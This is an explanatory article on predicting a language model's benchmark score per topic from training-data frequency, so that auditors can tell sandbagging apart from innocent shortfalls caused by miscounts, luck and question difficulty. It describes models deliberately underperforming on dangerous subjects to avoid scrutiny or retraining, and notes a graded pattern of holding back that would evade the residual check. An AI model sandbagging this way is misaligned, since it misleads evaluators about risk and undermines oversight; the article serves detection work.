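# Innocent causes of an AI model's unexpectedly low score on a topic

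## Predicting a topic score from training data

Sandbagging is when a language model deliberately does worse on an evaluation than it could. It matters because governments and AI companies use evaluations to judge which models are dangerous. If a model sandbags on questions about pathogens, people who read its score will underestimate the risk. The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested models released up to October 2025. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says they can sometimes sandbag when a tester prompts them to, but that there was no evidence yet of them attempting it spontaneously. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026), a paper on detecting sandbagging, cites earlier experiments in which some models did underperform strategically of their own accord, but how often this happens is still unknown.

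A low score alone does not show whether a model lacks the knowledge or is withholding it. Most detection methods try to elicit hidden ability, which, as *Below-Chance Blindness* points out, leaves evaluators unable to tell from the answers alone that a model is performing below its ability. To call a score too low, an auditor needs a number to compare it with.

The predicted score has to be specific to a topic, because a model's motive to underperform probably is too. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes the concern that a model that recognises a test may underperform in fields such as biosynthesis or cyberoffense, where a high score could bring extra scrutiny, retraining or withdrawal from deployment. The model would have no such reason to do badly on French history, so its average over a broad test might hardly change.

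An auditor can predict a model's score on each topic from the training data, because language models learn a fact better when many documents repeat it. The auditor takes a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions (*items*) with an answer key, and sorts the items into *topics* such as virology or contract law. For each topic, the auditor counts the relevant documents in the training data, plots score against count, and fits a curve. The curve gives the *frequency-based prediction*, which is the score to expect from a model of a given size on a topic with a given count. The *residual* is the model's actual score minus this prediction, and a negative residual is a *shortfall*. If the curve gives 60% for virology and the model scores 45%, the residual is −15 points.

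A large shortfall can be a sign of sandbagging, but an honest model, meaning one that is trying to answer as well as it can, also falls short when something other than frequency makes a topic hard for it. How large a shortfall must be before it deserves an auditor's attention depends on how well frequency predicts scores, which researchers have measured while studying ordinary errors of recall.

### Counting relevant documents

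Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, estimated how much training data was relevant to a question by counting the documents that mention both the entity in the question and the entity in the answer. If a question asks in which city the poet Dante was born, the two entities are Dante Alighieri and Florence. Many documents mention Florence without helping with Dante's birthplace, but the reasoning is that a text which names both will often state the relation between them. To find these documents, a program called an entity linker goes through the training data and records which people, places and things each document mentions. Counting the two entities together matters because, among questions whose entities appeared together in fewer than five documents, the count of either entity alone no longer tracked accuracy.

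To check how often the counted documents were relevant, the researchers drew 300 question-answer pairs from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, and read one randomly chosen counted document for each. Of these documents, 33% contained enough to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant but not sufficient. The count's precision is therefore roughly 60% if both groups are treated as relevant.

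Useless documents in the count distort the predicted score only if their share differs between topics. The curve uses a logarithmic scale, so if 40% of the counted documents are useless on every topic, all the topics shift by the same amount and the fit absorbs the shift. But a topic full of ambiguous names will collect too many false hits, so its count and the score the auditor expects will both be too high.

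Kandpal and colleagues grouped the questions by their number of relevant documents, with each group covering a tenfold range, and plotted accuracy for several families of models whose training data is public. The largest was BLOOM-176B, a multilingual model with 176 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which they tested in English. Its accuracy on TriviaQA rose from 25% to above 55% as the number of relevant documents went from 10 to 10,000, an average of about ten percentage points for each tenfold increase. Accuracy also rose with model size. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, BLOOM-176B was over four times as accurate as the smallest BLOOM model, which has 560 million parameters. The curves were similar on a second question set, Natural Questions, and the researchers supported the correlation with a comparison to human accuracy and a retraining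 experiment.

An auditor could predict a topic score directly from such a curve. Suppose half the items of a topic have about 10 relevant documents each and the other half about 10,000. BLOOM-176B should then score around 40% on the topic, and a score of 30% would be ten points below the prediction.

Most developers keep their training data private, but counts from a public collection can roughly stand in for it. When Kandpal and colleagues ranked the TriviaQA questions by number of relevant documents in five separate collections, the rankings agreed closely, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. Substitutes that take less work, such as Wikipedia page views, do worse. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt, 2026) counted how often 2,000 entities appear in the 7.4 trillion tokens (words and word fragments) of the published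 training set for OLMo, a family of models, and compared the counts with views of each entity's Wikipedia page. The rank correlation averaged about 0.76 over all the entities, but the sample consisted of the 200 rarest and the 200 most frequent entities of each type, and almost any measure of fame can separate those two groups. The correlation was 0.41 among the frequent entities alone and 0.10 among the rare ones, so page views carry almost no information about exposure for the entities models have learned least about.

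### A formula with size and frequency

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, combined the two influences, model size and topic frequency, in one equation:

quality = σ(1.48 · log₁₀ P + 0.46 · log₁₀ S − 5.19)

*Quality* is a score between 0 and 1 for how well a model recalls scholarly references on a topic. *P* is the model's number of parameters, in billions. *S* is the number of works that OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly publications, returns when its titles and abstracts are searched for the topic. It stands in for how often the topic appears in the training data. The logarithm log₁₀ counts factors of ten, so log₁₀ of 100,000 is 5. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, with σ(0) = 0.5. The weights 1.48 and 0.46 set the effect of a tenfold increase in model size and topic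 frequency, respectively, and −5.19 shifts the curve sideways to fit the measured scores.

To get those scores, the researchers asked each model for ten references on each of 24 topics, from "energy", with 8.6 million works in the catalogue, down to "school dropout prevention in rural areas", with 32. An automated service, SourceVerify, compared each reference's title, authors, year, venue and identifier with real records, and any contradicted field counted against the model. A separate language model judged whether the reference was on topic. Quality is the product of the two scores. The first author co-founded SourceVerify, so his four co-authors compared it with human raters. The service agreed with the raters on 94.4% of ratings and never passed a fabricated reference as real.

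The fit is based on 16 dense models, which use all of their parameters for every token. They range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and come from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. Each model has a score on each of 24 topics, for a total of 384 scores.

Smith and colleagues explain the curve's shape by interference between concepts. A network has to store more concepts than it has independent directions, so the stored concepts overlap and interfere with one another. A larger network has more directions and therefore less interference, while a concept repeated more often in the training data leaves a stronger trace. The model recalls a concept when its trace stands out above the interference, so recall depends on the ratio of the two. If trace strength grows as a power of frequency, and the number of directions as a power of size, then the logarithm of that ratio is a weighted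 sum of log S and log P, which the logistic function converts to a value between 0 and 1. Smith and colleagues present this as a motivation for the formula, not a proof, since other explanations could lead to a similar curve.

The coefficients make sense only if P is in billions of parameters. If P were a plain count, the formula would predict a score above 0.999 on every topic for any model with a billion parameters or more, but the smallest model in the study, Llama 3.2 1B, scored 0.078. With P in billions, the predictions for a model with 405 billion parameters average 0.67 over the 24 topics. The two models of that size in the study scored 0.638 and 0.703.

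The formula gives these expected scores for three sizes and three frequencies:

| Parameters | 1,000 works | 100,000 works | 10 million works |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 billion | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| 70 billion | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| 405 billion | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.87 |

In the middle of its range, the predicted score rises by about 0.11 for each tenfold increase in frequency. This is close to BLOOM's gain on trivia questions, which is roughly ten points per tenfold increase. The tasks and the scoring differ, so the match may be partly luck.

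The formula accounts for about 60% of the variance in the 384 scores (R² = 0.599). Model size alone accounts for 42.1%, and topic frequency adds 17.8%. The smaller figure matters more for an audit, because the audited model's size is the same on every topic and cannot explain why it does better on one than on another. Frequency explains less than a third of the variance that size leaves unexplained.

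### How large a gap is ordinary

For a model with 70 billion parameters and a topic with 100,000 works, the size term is 2.73 (the logarithm of 70 is 1.845) and the frequency term is 0.46 × 5, or 2.30. Subtracting 5.19 from their sum gives −0.16, which the logistic function converts to an expected score of 0.46. If the model scores 0.28, the residual is −0.18, and anyone who looked at this topic alone would conclude that the model had lost two fifths of its expected performance.

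Gaps of that size are common. Smith and colleagues divided their predictions into thirds and found that the residuals had a standard deviation of 0.108 in the lowest third, 0.181 in the middle and 0.200 in the highest. (A prediction of 0.46 belongs to the middle third if the thirds split the scale evenly, and to the highest if each holds the same number of observations, because most of the models are small and score low. The difference matters little here.) If the residuals roughly follow a bell curve, about one topic in six, or four of the 24, will fall short by a standard deviation or more. A model would probably gain little by sandbagging on references about microfinance or bed nets, so these gaps are presumably innocent.

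An error in the frequency count could produce such a gap by itself only if the count were off by a factor of about 50. The expected score drops from 0.46 to 0.28 when the topic has about 2,000 works instead of 100,000. A miscount by a factor of two or three barely changes the expected score, so most of the scatter must have other causes.

Some of the spread in scores is probably due to chance. Each score is based on about ten references. If each reference were marked right or wrong, with a true success rate of 0.46, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of 0.16. References can earn partial credit, so the effect of chance is likely smaller than that, but not negligible. An auditor with several hundred items on a topic can expect this part of the spread to shrink.

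Testing more items does not shrink the differences between models. Llama models score above the common curve, while Gemma and Qwen models score below it. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.322, but Qwen3 8B, which has the same number of parameters, scored 0.054 with its reasoning mode off. Even two releases from one family can differ widely. The formula predicts an average of 0.42 over the 24 topics for a model with 70 billion parameters, but Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.607 and Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.446. Smith and colleagues attribute such offsets to training procedure and data selection, which the formula leaves out.

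Comparing a model with the common curve can hide sandbagging or wrongly suggest it. Llama 3.1 70B could deliberately score 0.18 lower on a typical topic and still land on the curve, so the auditor would notice nothing. A Gemma model would fall below the curve on most topics even without sandbagging. The auditor can avoid both errors by fitting the constant (the −5.19) separately for the audited model, using its scores on all the topics. The residual then shows how the model does on one topic relative to its own general level. This also works for GPT-5, Claude and Grok, whose developers do not disclose parameter counts, because the fitted constant absorbs the size term and the auditor no longer needs to know P.

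For a model whose scores hardly depend on topic frequency, a prediction from frequency is hardly better than the model's own average over all topics. Two of the strongest models in the study are like this. Apart from one refusal and one empty answer, Smith and colleagues had scores for 38 models on all 24 topics. Quality rose with frequency in 37 of the 38, with a median rank correlation of 0.55, but the correlation was only 0.02 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and −0.04 for Grok 3. Smith and colleagues attribute the DeepSeek result to a ceiling, because the model's average of 0.847 was the highest of all and left little room for differences between topics. However, it scored only 0.43 on the rarest topic, school dropout prevention in rural areas, compared with 0.90 on climate change. A ceiling is a less convincing explanation for Grok 3, which averaged 0.690, below GPT-5's 0.762, and Smith and colleagues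 do not offer another.

The coefficients also come from one kind of fact. Scholarly references are unusually regular, the topics were all in English, and every model got the same prompt. Smith and colleagues warn against treating the fitted numbers as universal constants, and an auditor with a virology benchmark would have to refit the curve to it. *S* is also an imperfect measure, because a topic with more papers has more facts to learn, so a high count does not guarantee that the training data repeats any particular fact. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a review of research on rarely mentioned facts, calls rarity in the data a "necessary but insufficient condition" for the kind of weak knowledge it describes. Language, culture, specialist field and date all affect how well a model retains what it has rarely seen.

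### From topics to single items

The curve predicts the score on a whole topic, and the items within a topic can differ a great deal. Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, works at the level of the single item. It estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each item from a table of right and wrong answers. The simplest version, known as the one-parameter or Rasch model, is

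P(correct) = 1/(1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

where P(correct) is the probability that the test-taker answers the item correctly (P no longer stands for parameters) and exp(x) is another way to write e^x. Only the gap between ability and difficulty matters. When the two are equal, the probability is one half. A test-taker one unit above the item's difficulty succeeds 73% of the time, and one who is two units below it succeeds 12% of the time. The "one parameter" is the difficulty, the only number that distinguishes one item from another.

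Ability and difficulty can't be observed directly, so the estimation looks for the values of both that make the observed answers most probable. Items that many able test-takers miss get high difficulty estimates, and test-takers who get difficult items right get high ability estimates. The scale has no natural zero, since adding the same amount to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction. The simple version also ignores guessing, so its predicted probability of a correct answer falls towards zero on very hard items, even though a blind guess on a four-option question is right a quarter of the time.

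A model's expected score on a topic is the average of these probabilities over the topic's items. For example, a model with an ability of 1 has chances of 73%, 50% and 12% of correctly answering three items with difficulties of 0, 1 and 3, so its expected score is about 45%.

This is the same logistic curve that Smith and colleagues fitted, and the two equations match term by term. The size term and the constant together correspond to ability, and the frequency term, with its sign reversed, corresponds to difficulty. The equations match only in form, because their quality score is a graded measure, not a probability. The frequency formula also assigns the same difficulty to any two topics with the same number of works, whereas the item response model uses the answers of many test-takers to estimate a separate difficulty for each item.

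## How an omitted cause becomes a shortfall on one topic

A curve fitted to frequency alone leaves out causes such as wrong answer keys and questions that need several steps, so their effects end up in the residuals. A topic's score can be written as a sum:

score = a + b · log₁₀ F + c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + noise − d

*F* is the number of relevant documents, *b* is the gain from a tenfold increase in that number, and *a* is a constant for the model. Each further cause has its own term. For example, *x₁* is the share of the topic's items that are multi-step, meaning they need several facts or operations in sequence, and *c₁* is how much being multi-step changes the chance of a right answer. If being multi-step lowers that chance by 40 percentage points and half the items are multi-step, the topic's score falls by 20 points. *Noise* is luck, and *d* is how much the model deliberately lowers its score,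 which is zero for an honest model.

Fitting the curve gives the auditor *a* and *b*, and the residual combines all the other terms. A 20-point loss therefore looks the same whether multi-step questions or sandbagging caused it.

The sum is a simplification, because causes more plausibly add up inside a logistic function, as size and frequency do in the formula of Smith and colleagues. Subtracting 1 inside that function lowers a score of 0.50 to 0.27, but a score of 0.90 only to 0.77. The same cause therefore lowers the score by fewer points on topics where the model is nearly perfect or scores near zero. In the middle of the range, a plain sum is accurate enough to show the effect of an omitted cause.

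### Where the cause occurs

Suppose a benchmark has five topics, each with between 100 and 1,000,000 relevant documents, and the model gains 10 points for each tenfold increase in documents. The model loses 40 points on each multi-step question, but the auditor doesn't know about these questions and fits a straight line to the scores. The table gives the scores for three ways of distributing the multi-step questions across topics, with the residuals in brackets.

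| Relevant documents | No multi-step items | A quarter of every topic | Half of the middle topic | Half of the two rarest topics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 40 | 30 (0) | 40 (+4) | 20 (0) |
| 1,000 | 50 | 40 (0) | 50 (+4) | 30 (−6) |
| 10,000 | 60 | 50 (0) | 40 (−16) | 60 (+8) |
| 100,000 | 70 | 60 (0) | 70 (+4) | 70 (+2) |
| 1,000,000 | 80 | 70 (0) | 80 (+4) | 80 (−4) |

When every topic has the same share of multi-step questions, every score drops by 10 points and the line drops with them. The model looks slightly weaker overall, but there are no residuals, so the auditor has no reason to suspect anything.

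When only the middle topic has them, it loses 20 points but has a residual of −16. The residual is 4 points smaller than the loss because the low score pulls the whole line down, which also gives the other topics small surpluses. With 57 topics instead of five, a low score in the middle of the range would barely move the line. Scores at the ends of the range pull it most. If the most common topic had lost the 20 points instead, the line would have tilted towards it, leaving a residual of only −8, and the rarest topic would have shown a shortfall of 4 points even though nothing had lowered its score. The auditor can avoid this by fitting the line to the other topics and using it to predict the affected topic's score, which recovers the full 20 points in both examples.

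The last column is the most misleading. Multi-step questions are now concentrated in the rare topics, so the auditor mistakes part of their effect for an effect of frequency and fits a slope of 16 points instead of 10. The rarest topic, which lost 20 points, lies exactly on the line. The most common topic has no multi-step questions but falls 4 points short. Leaving out one topic at a time doesn't solve this, because the remaining topics still include one with the same hidden cause.

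The size of the tilt follows from a standard formula:

fitted slope = b + c · Cov(x, log₁₀ F) / Var(log₁₀ F)

Cov is the covariance, which is negative when the cause is more common in rare topics, and Var is the variance. In the example, the covariance is −0.3 and the variance is 2, so the tilt is −40 × (−0.3)/2, or +6 points. Economists call this the omitted-variable bias formula, and statisticians call it Cochran's formula (*Interpretable sensitivity analysis for the Baron-Kenny approach to mediation with unmeasured confounding*, 2022).

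The formula comes from splitting x into the part that a straight line in log frequency can predict and the rest. The predictable part changes the fitted line, and only the rest shows up in the residuals. If the share of multi-step questions fell steadily from 40% in the rarest topic to 0% in the most common, the line would account for their whole effect. The same is true of *d*, so a model that held back a little more on each rarer topic could leave no residual, although there is no reason to expect this pattern from a model that sandbags on one dangerous subject.

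### Whether rare questions are simply harder

The published curves could have the same problem. If questions about rare facts were harder for some other reason, models would do worse on them even if frequency had no effect. Kandpal and colleagues tested this in two ways.

Kandpal and colleagues first looked at how well people did on Natural Questions. Five people had answered each question with the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them, and the researchers compared one person's answer with those of the other four. People were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the opposite of the pattern in models. The researchers suggest that questions about rare things are more often simple and factual, and that the Wikipedia pages about those things are shorter and easier to search.

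Since these people had the text, their accuracy is little evidence of how hard the facts are to remember, but it does suggest that the rare questions are no harder to understand. GPT-Neo models also did better on rare questions than on common ones when the researchers gave them a 300-word passage containing the answer. If rare questions are slightly easier to understand, then difficulty rises with frequency, and the formula for the tilt implies that the published slopes slightly understate the effect of frequency.

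The second test changed the training data. The researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a collection of English web text. They then took 100 TriviaQA questions from each tenfold range of document counts, deleted every document relevant to those questions, and trained a new model on what was left. The new model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents. Both models did badly on questions that had few, and the difference between them was small.

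This is stronger evidence than a correlation because both models were asked the same questions, so wording, difficulty and answer keys can't explain the drop. However, the new model was also slightly worse in general, because the deletions removed about 30% of C4 and it trained for 30% fewer steps. Kandpal and colleagues looked only at the questions whose documents they had deleted, which doesn't remove this general decline, but the decline is unlikely to account for a large drop on the questions with the most documents.

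A more recent experiment varied exposure by degrees instead of removing it. In *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026), researchers further trained existing models on biographies of 100 fictional people, arranged in pairs. They started from the same saved model each time and changed only how often each person appeared with a given keyword. When a prompt favoured neither person in a pair, these frequencies could change which one the model chose. Because the experiment used further training on invented biographies, it doesn't measure how large the effect is in ordinary training.

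Frequency therefore has an effect of its own, but these experiments don't rule out other causes, and in some tasks other causes explain nearly all the variation. Yu, Sie and colleagues (2020), in *Word Frequency Does Not Predict Grammatical Knowledge in Language Models*, tested whether three early models preferred sentences like "the cat walks" to "the cat walk", using at least 700 nouns per model. Some nouns were consistently easier than others, and nouns that were easy for one model tended to be easy for another, with a significant positive correlation in 24 of 30 comparisons between models. But frequency explained at most 0.1% of the variation, even though the most common nouns were over 10,000 times as frequent as the rarest. Luck can't explain differences that recur in separate models, so something about the nouns other than their frequency must matter.

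Frequency and other causes can also be hard to separate. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, gave arithmetic problems to GPT-J-6B, a model with 6 billion parameters. With two worked examples in the prompt, its accuracy on multiplication was 77.6 percentage points higher when the first number was among the most frequent tenth in its training data than when it was among the least frequent tenth. The researchers make no causal claim and say that confounders may remain. One likely confounder is difficulty, since numbers such as 10 and 20 are both more common in text and easier to multiply by than numbers such as 37 and 83.

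For addition, the gap was only 16.8 points, partly because the model already got 88% of the additions right. The gain from frequency therefore depends on both the task and the model. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained a series of models on the same data and found a correlation between term frequency and accuracy only in models with at least 2.8 billion parameters, and only after 45% of training. For recall of facts in several languages, *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that the correlation emerged early. Using a single value of *b* for every topic is therefore an approximation. If accuracy on one topic depends more or less on frequency than accuracy on the rest, that difference alone will produce a residual.

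### Luck

A model can also fall short because the test happened to include questions it couldn't answer. The usual measure of this is the standard error, the typical distance between a measured score and the score the model would get on an unlimited supply of similar questions. For items marked right or wrong, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives it as

standard error = √(s(1 − s)/n)

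where *s* is the score and *n* is the number of items. With 100 items and a score of 0.50, it is 0.05. An honest model whose true score equals the prediction will land within 1.96 standard errors of it, or about 10 points, 95% of the time. It will fall further below in 2.5% of cases.

That is a reasonable threshold for one topic chosen in advance, but an auditor who searches all the topics for shortfalls will find some by luck. The widely used test MMLU has 57 topics. Even if the curve is exactly right, an average of 57 × 0.025, or about 1.4, of them will fall below the threshold. If luck is independent across topics, the chance that at least one will is 76%.

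The auditor can bring that chance down to 5% by dividing the 5% among the 57 topics, a method known as a Bonferroni correction. This raises the threshold to 3.13 standard errors, or almost 16 points, which makes real shortfalls harder to detect. A model that sandbagged by 10 points on one topic would cross the new threshold only about 13% of the time. With 400 items on the topic, the standard error halves and the chance of detection rises to about 81%. Such corrections also matter in ordinary comparisons of models. When *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for these statistics, re-analysed a public ranking, a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not significant after correction.

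These figures use a bell curve as an approximation. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), a position paper, argues against such error bars for tests with fewer than a few hundred items, which would include many single topics. The approximation makes little difference at a score of 0.50, where an exact calculation gives 1.6 topics instead of 1.4. It fails badly near 0 or 1. For a model that gets all 100 items right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the model's true score were certain.

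Related questions are a more serious problem. A virology topic may have five questions about the same virus, and a model that knows little about that virus will probably miss several of them. Those five questions provide less information than five unrelated ones. If 100 questions came in 20 such groups and the model got each group either all right or all wrong, the test would amount to 20 questions, and the standard error would be 0.11 instead of 0.05.

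Miller's correction covers the cases between full dependence and none. For every pair of items in the same group, it multiplies the two items' distances from the average score:

clustered standard error = √(SE² + (1/n²) · Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

SE is the ordinary standard error, s̄ is the average score, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different items within a group. When related items tend to be right or wrong together, the products in the sum are mostly positive, which makes the clustered standard error larger than the ordinary one. Miller found that it was 3.05 times as large on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which repeats the same mathematics questions in several languages, and only 1.10 on the reading test RACE-H.

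If the items in each of the 57 topics were as closely related as those in MGSM, an auditor who ignored this and kept the 10-point threshold would flag eight or nine topics by chance, instead of one or two. Correcting for this requires knowing which items are related, and a benchmark may not record that.

Topics can also be related. Smith and colleagues used 24 topics, four from each of six themes, and warn that their standard errors are too small because the calculation treats all the scores as independent. When topics are related, the average number of false alarms stays the same, but the alarms tend to occur together. Three neighbouring biology topics that all fall short are therefore weaker evidence than three unrelated topics that do.

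An auditor who can't get more items can ask each one several times. The noise comes partly from the choice of items and partly from randomness in the model's answers, and repetition reduces only the second part. In one of Miller's examples, which has items of every difficulty, four answers per item halve the score's variance, and no number of repetitions can remove more than two thirds of it.

Testing more items per topic reduces the effect of luck but not the effects of the omitted causes. With 10,000 items per topic, the standard error would be at most half a percentage point, and nearly every topic would differ significantly from the curve. Luck probably didn't produce a significant shortfall, but multi-step questions or wrong answer keys may have. It is better to compare a topic's shortfall with the spread of residuals across all the topics, since that spread includes the ordinary effects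 of causes the curve leaves out.

### Errors in the frequency count

The prediction can also be wrong because the auditor miscounted the documents. At 10 points per tenfold increase, a count that is ten times too high produces a shortfall of 10 points. This could easily happen when the training data is private and the auditor counts documents in a public collection instead. If the developer had filtered out 99% of the documents on pathogens, the public count would be 100 times too high for that topic. A model that wasn't deliberately underperforming would then score about 20 points below the prediction on the subject that worries the auditor.

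Counting mentions by searching for a name can also give the wrong total, because the search misses other ways of referring to the same thing and picks up other things that share the name. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, give the example of the Buffalo Bills, an American football team. A text may call them "the Bills" or "the team", while "Buffalo" may mean the team or the city. The researchers labelled the people, places and things mentioned throughout English Wikipedia and compared searches by label with searches by name. The share of correct results stayed above 97% for labels but fell as low as 27% for names. They also found that models learn facts better from text that names the entities explicitly, so a model can learn more about one topic than another even if both have equally many mentions.

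Even a perfect search for names would not show whether a text states the fact in question. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) counts a fact as present whenever its two entities occur in the same sentence, while Kandpal and colleagues require only that they occur in the same document. The stricter rule excludes many irrelevant texts but misses facts spread over two sentences. Kandpal and colleagues also discarded questions with a count of zero, because those counts probably resulted from entity linker errors. An auditor who does this has to exclude the same questions from the model's observed score, so that the score and the prediction cover the same set.

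Some errors are too small to matter. Biderman and colleagues point out that their models trained on about 300 billion of the 334 billion tokens in a collection, so a count of documents in the collection may include some the models never saw. If the unseen tenth is a random sample, it changes the prediction by about half a point.

Averaging the raw counts before predicting a score causes a much larger error. For the topic whose items have either 10 or 10,000 relevant documents, BLOOM-176B's expected score was 40%. An auditor who averaged the counts first would get about 5,000 documents per item and read an expected score of about 52% off the curve, so the model would appear to fall 12 points short. The auditor has to predict the score on each item separately and average the predictions, or average the logarithms of the counts if the curve is close to a straight line.

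Even errors that are random across topics have a systematic effect, because they flatten the fitted line. *The Role of Measured Covariates in Assessing Sensitivity to Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) gives the standard result:

fitted slope = b · Var(true log₁₀ F) / (Var(true log₁₀ F) + Var(error))

In the example with five topics, the variance of the true log counts is 2. If the counts are typically wrong by a factor of five in either direction, the variance of the error is about 0.5, and the slope falls from 10 points to 8. The prediction for the rarest topic rises from 40 to 44, so an honest model scores 4 points below the prediction even if the auditor counted that topic correctly. Specialised dangerous subjects are probably rare in most training data, which makes them more likely to show this false shortfall. Adding other causes to the regression doesn't fix this, because an error in one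 predictor also biases the estimated effects of the others, as *Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors* (2025) explains.

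## Difficulty of the questions themselves

Two questions can depend on the same fact and still differ in difficulty. "How many people does one measles patient typically infect?" only requires a model to recall a number. "What share of a population must get a vaccine that is 97% effective to stop measles from spreading?" requires the same number and a calculation. Both questions are about the same disease, so their expected scores on the frequency curve are about the same. A topic with many questions like the second will score below the curve.

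An item's *intrinsic difficulty* is whatever makes it hard apart from how familiar the facts it needs are. Item response theory instead estimates difficulty from models' answers, so its estimate reflects every reason a particular group of models got the item wrong. For example, naming the mayor of a small village has little intrinsic difficulty, because anyone who knows the name can answer, but its measured difficulty will be high because few models have learned the name. Measured difficulty also depends on which models are tested. A programming question will look harder if the auditor measures it on models that were trained on little code.

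### Familiar text with a hard question

In *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance*, Yauney, Reif and Mimno (2023) built two tasks from posts on two internet forums, one about bicycles and one about theoretical computer science. A language model could easily tell which forum a post came from, but it did no better than a coin toss at telling whether the post was made before or after noon. The wording of the posts was about equally close to the training data in both tasks, so closeness can't explain the difference in accuracy.

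The noon task is an extreme case. A post contains hardly any evidence of the hour, so people would presumably fail too. Exam questions normally have answers that a test-taker can work out, and an auditor can't infer from the noon task how much the difficulty of such questions varies.

The researchers also tested whether models did better on tasks in BIG-bench Lite, a varied collection, when the text was closer to their training data. They compared six measures of closeness, including overlap in word pairs and how well a model could predict the text, with the scores of three models. They tested two of the models both with and without worked examples. None of the 30 correlations was significant after correction for the number of tests. Within single tasks, the items a model got right were no closer to any training document than those it got wrong.

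The comparison between tasks is weak evidence that closeness has no effect, because there were few tasks. The published p-values imply about 16, and with so few, a correlation has to reach roughly 0.7 to pass the corrected threshold. The strongest correlation, 0.67, came close. It was for Flan-T5 XL, the best of the three models, which scored higher on tasks with more familiar word pairs. Yauney and colleagues also point out that their models had at most 7 billion parameters, and that closeness might matter more above some size. If a model fails at nearly every task, its scores can't be used to work out what makes one task easier than another.

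These results don't contradict the frequency curves, because closeness of text differs from the number of documents that contain a fact. Kandpal and colleagues also used trivia questions, which mostly test recall, while many BIG-bench tasks test something else. The more a topic's items require besides recall, the less an auditor should rely on frequency alone to predict the score.

### Features that make items hard

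To correct the prediction, the auditor has to know which properties make an item hard. Cui, Debelak and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Something Hard(er)?*, looked for such properties in three benchmarks. GSM8K consists of arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren. The researchers took six tasks from BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) that require logical reasoning, such as working out the order of objects from clues. In Winogrande, the model chooses which of two nouns fits a blank in a sentence.

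The researchers started from existing records of 5,000 models' answers to GSM8K and Winogrande and 3,811 models' answers to the BBH tasks. They estimated each item's difficulty from these records with the one-parameter item response model. They then showed a language model sets of hard and easy items with their difficulty estimates and asked it to propose properties that might explain the difference. A second language model marked which items had each property. The researchers kept the properties that best predicted difficulty and tested them on items not used in the search.

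The table lists some of the properties they found. *Added difficulty* is how much harder items with the property are, on average, than items without it, in the units of the item response model. *Effect size* is that difference divided by the typical spread of difficulty (Cohen's d, for which 0.5 counts as medium and 0.8 as large). The last column converts the difference into the chance of success on an item with the property, for a model that would have a 50% chance on an item without it.

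| Benchmark | Property of the item | Share of items | Added difficulty | Effect size | 50% becomes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | Intermediate results feed later calculations | 51% | 1.50 | 0.90 | 18% |
| GSM8K | Solver must work out a rate, ratio or percentage, not just apply one | 9% | 2.04 | 1.17 | 12% |
| GSM8K | Solver must set up and solve an equation | 4% | 1.43 | 0.79 | 19% |
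| BBH | Five or seven objects to put in order, not three | 24% | 1.37 | 1.34 | 20% |
| BBH | The text states the answer outright | 20% | −1.28 | −1.21 | 78% |
| Winogrande | Solver must infer an unstated link between cause and effect | 26% | 0.92 | 0.56 | 29% |
| Winogrande | Solver must keep apart the roles of two people | 20% | 0.74 | 0.45 | 32% |

Differences this large can easily lower a topic's score. Suppose 40% of the items in one topic require the solver to work out a rate, compared with 9% in other topics. If the solver has a 12% chance of getting those items right and a 50% chance on the rest, the topic will score about 12 points below the others, even if its facts are just as common in the training data.

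The individual figures are rough. Only eight of the 200 GSM8K test items required an equation, and the 95% interval for their added difficulty runs from about 0.5 to 2.3. An auditor also can't add the effects together, because the properties overlap. For example, a problem that needs an equation often needs several calculations too. Some properties that predict measured difficulty aren't intrinsic to the question. The largest of the main GSM8K effects, 3.70, came from two items with faulty answer keys.

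Together, the properties predicted 37% of the variance in difficulty among new GSM8K items and 58% among new BBH items, but only 9% on Winogrande. An auditor who corrects for known properties will therefore remove only part of the effect of difficulty, and very little of it on some kinds of question.

### Rewriting questions to test for causes

Items with a given property might be hard for some other reason, so Cui and colleagues rewrote questions to change only that property. One GSM8K problem asks for the total cost of shorts, trousers and shoes. The harder version adds shirts, so the solver must track four kinds of clothing. Another problem gives the average distance that four dogs need to walk and asks for the last dog's distance. The easier version has three dogs. Two language models solved every rewritten question from scratch, and the researchers used only the rewrites that both accepted.

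Repeating the test on thousands of models would have cost too much, so the researchers used 17 models for GSM8K and 16 for BBH, all with fewer than 30 billion parameters. They compared average accuracy on the original and rewritten questions:

| Benchmark | Change | Number of rewrites | Original | Rewritten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | Made harder | 141 | 45.0% | 29.8% |
| GSM8K | Made easier | 51 | 25.6% | 57.8% |
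| BBH | Made harder | 67 | 60.6% | 36.8% |
| BBH | Made easier | 55 | 36.8% | 65.3% |

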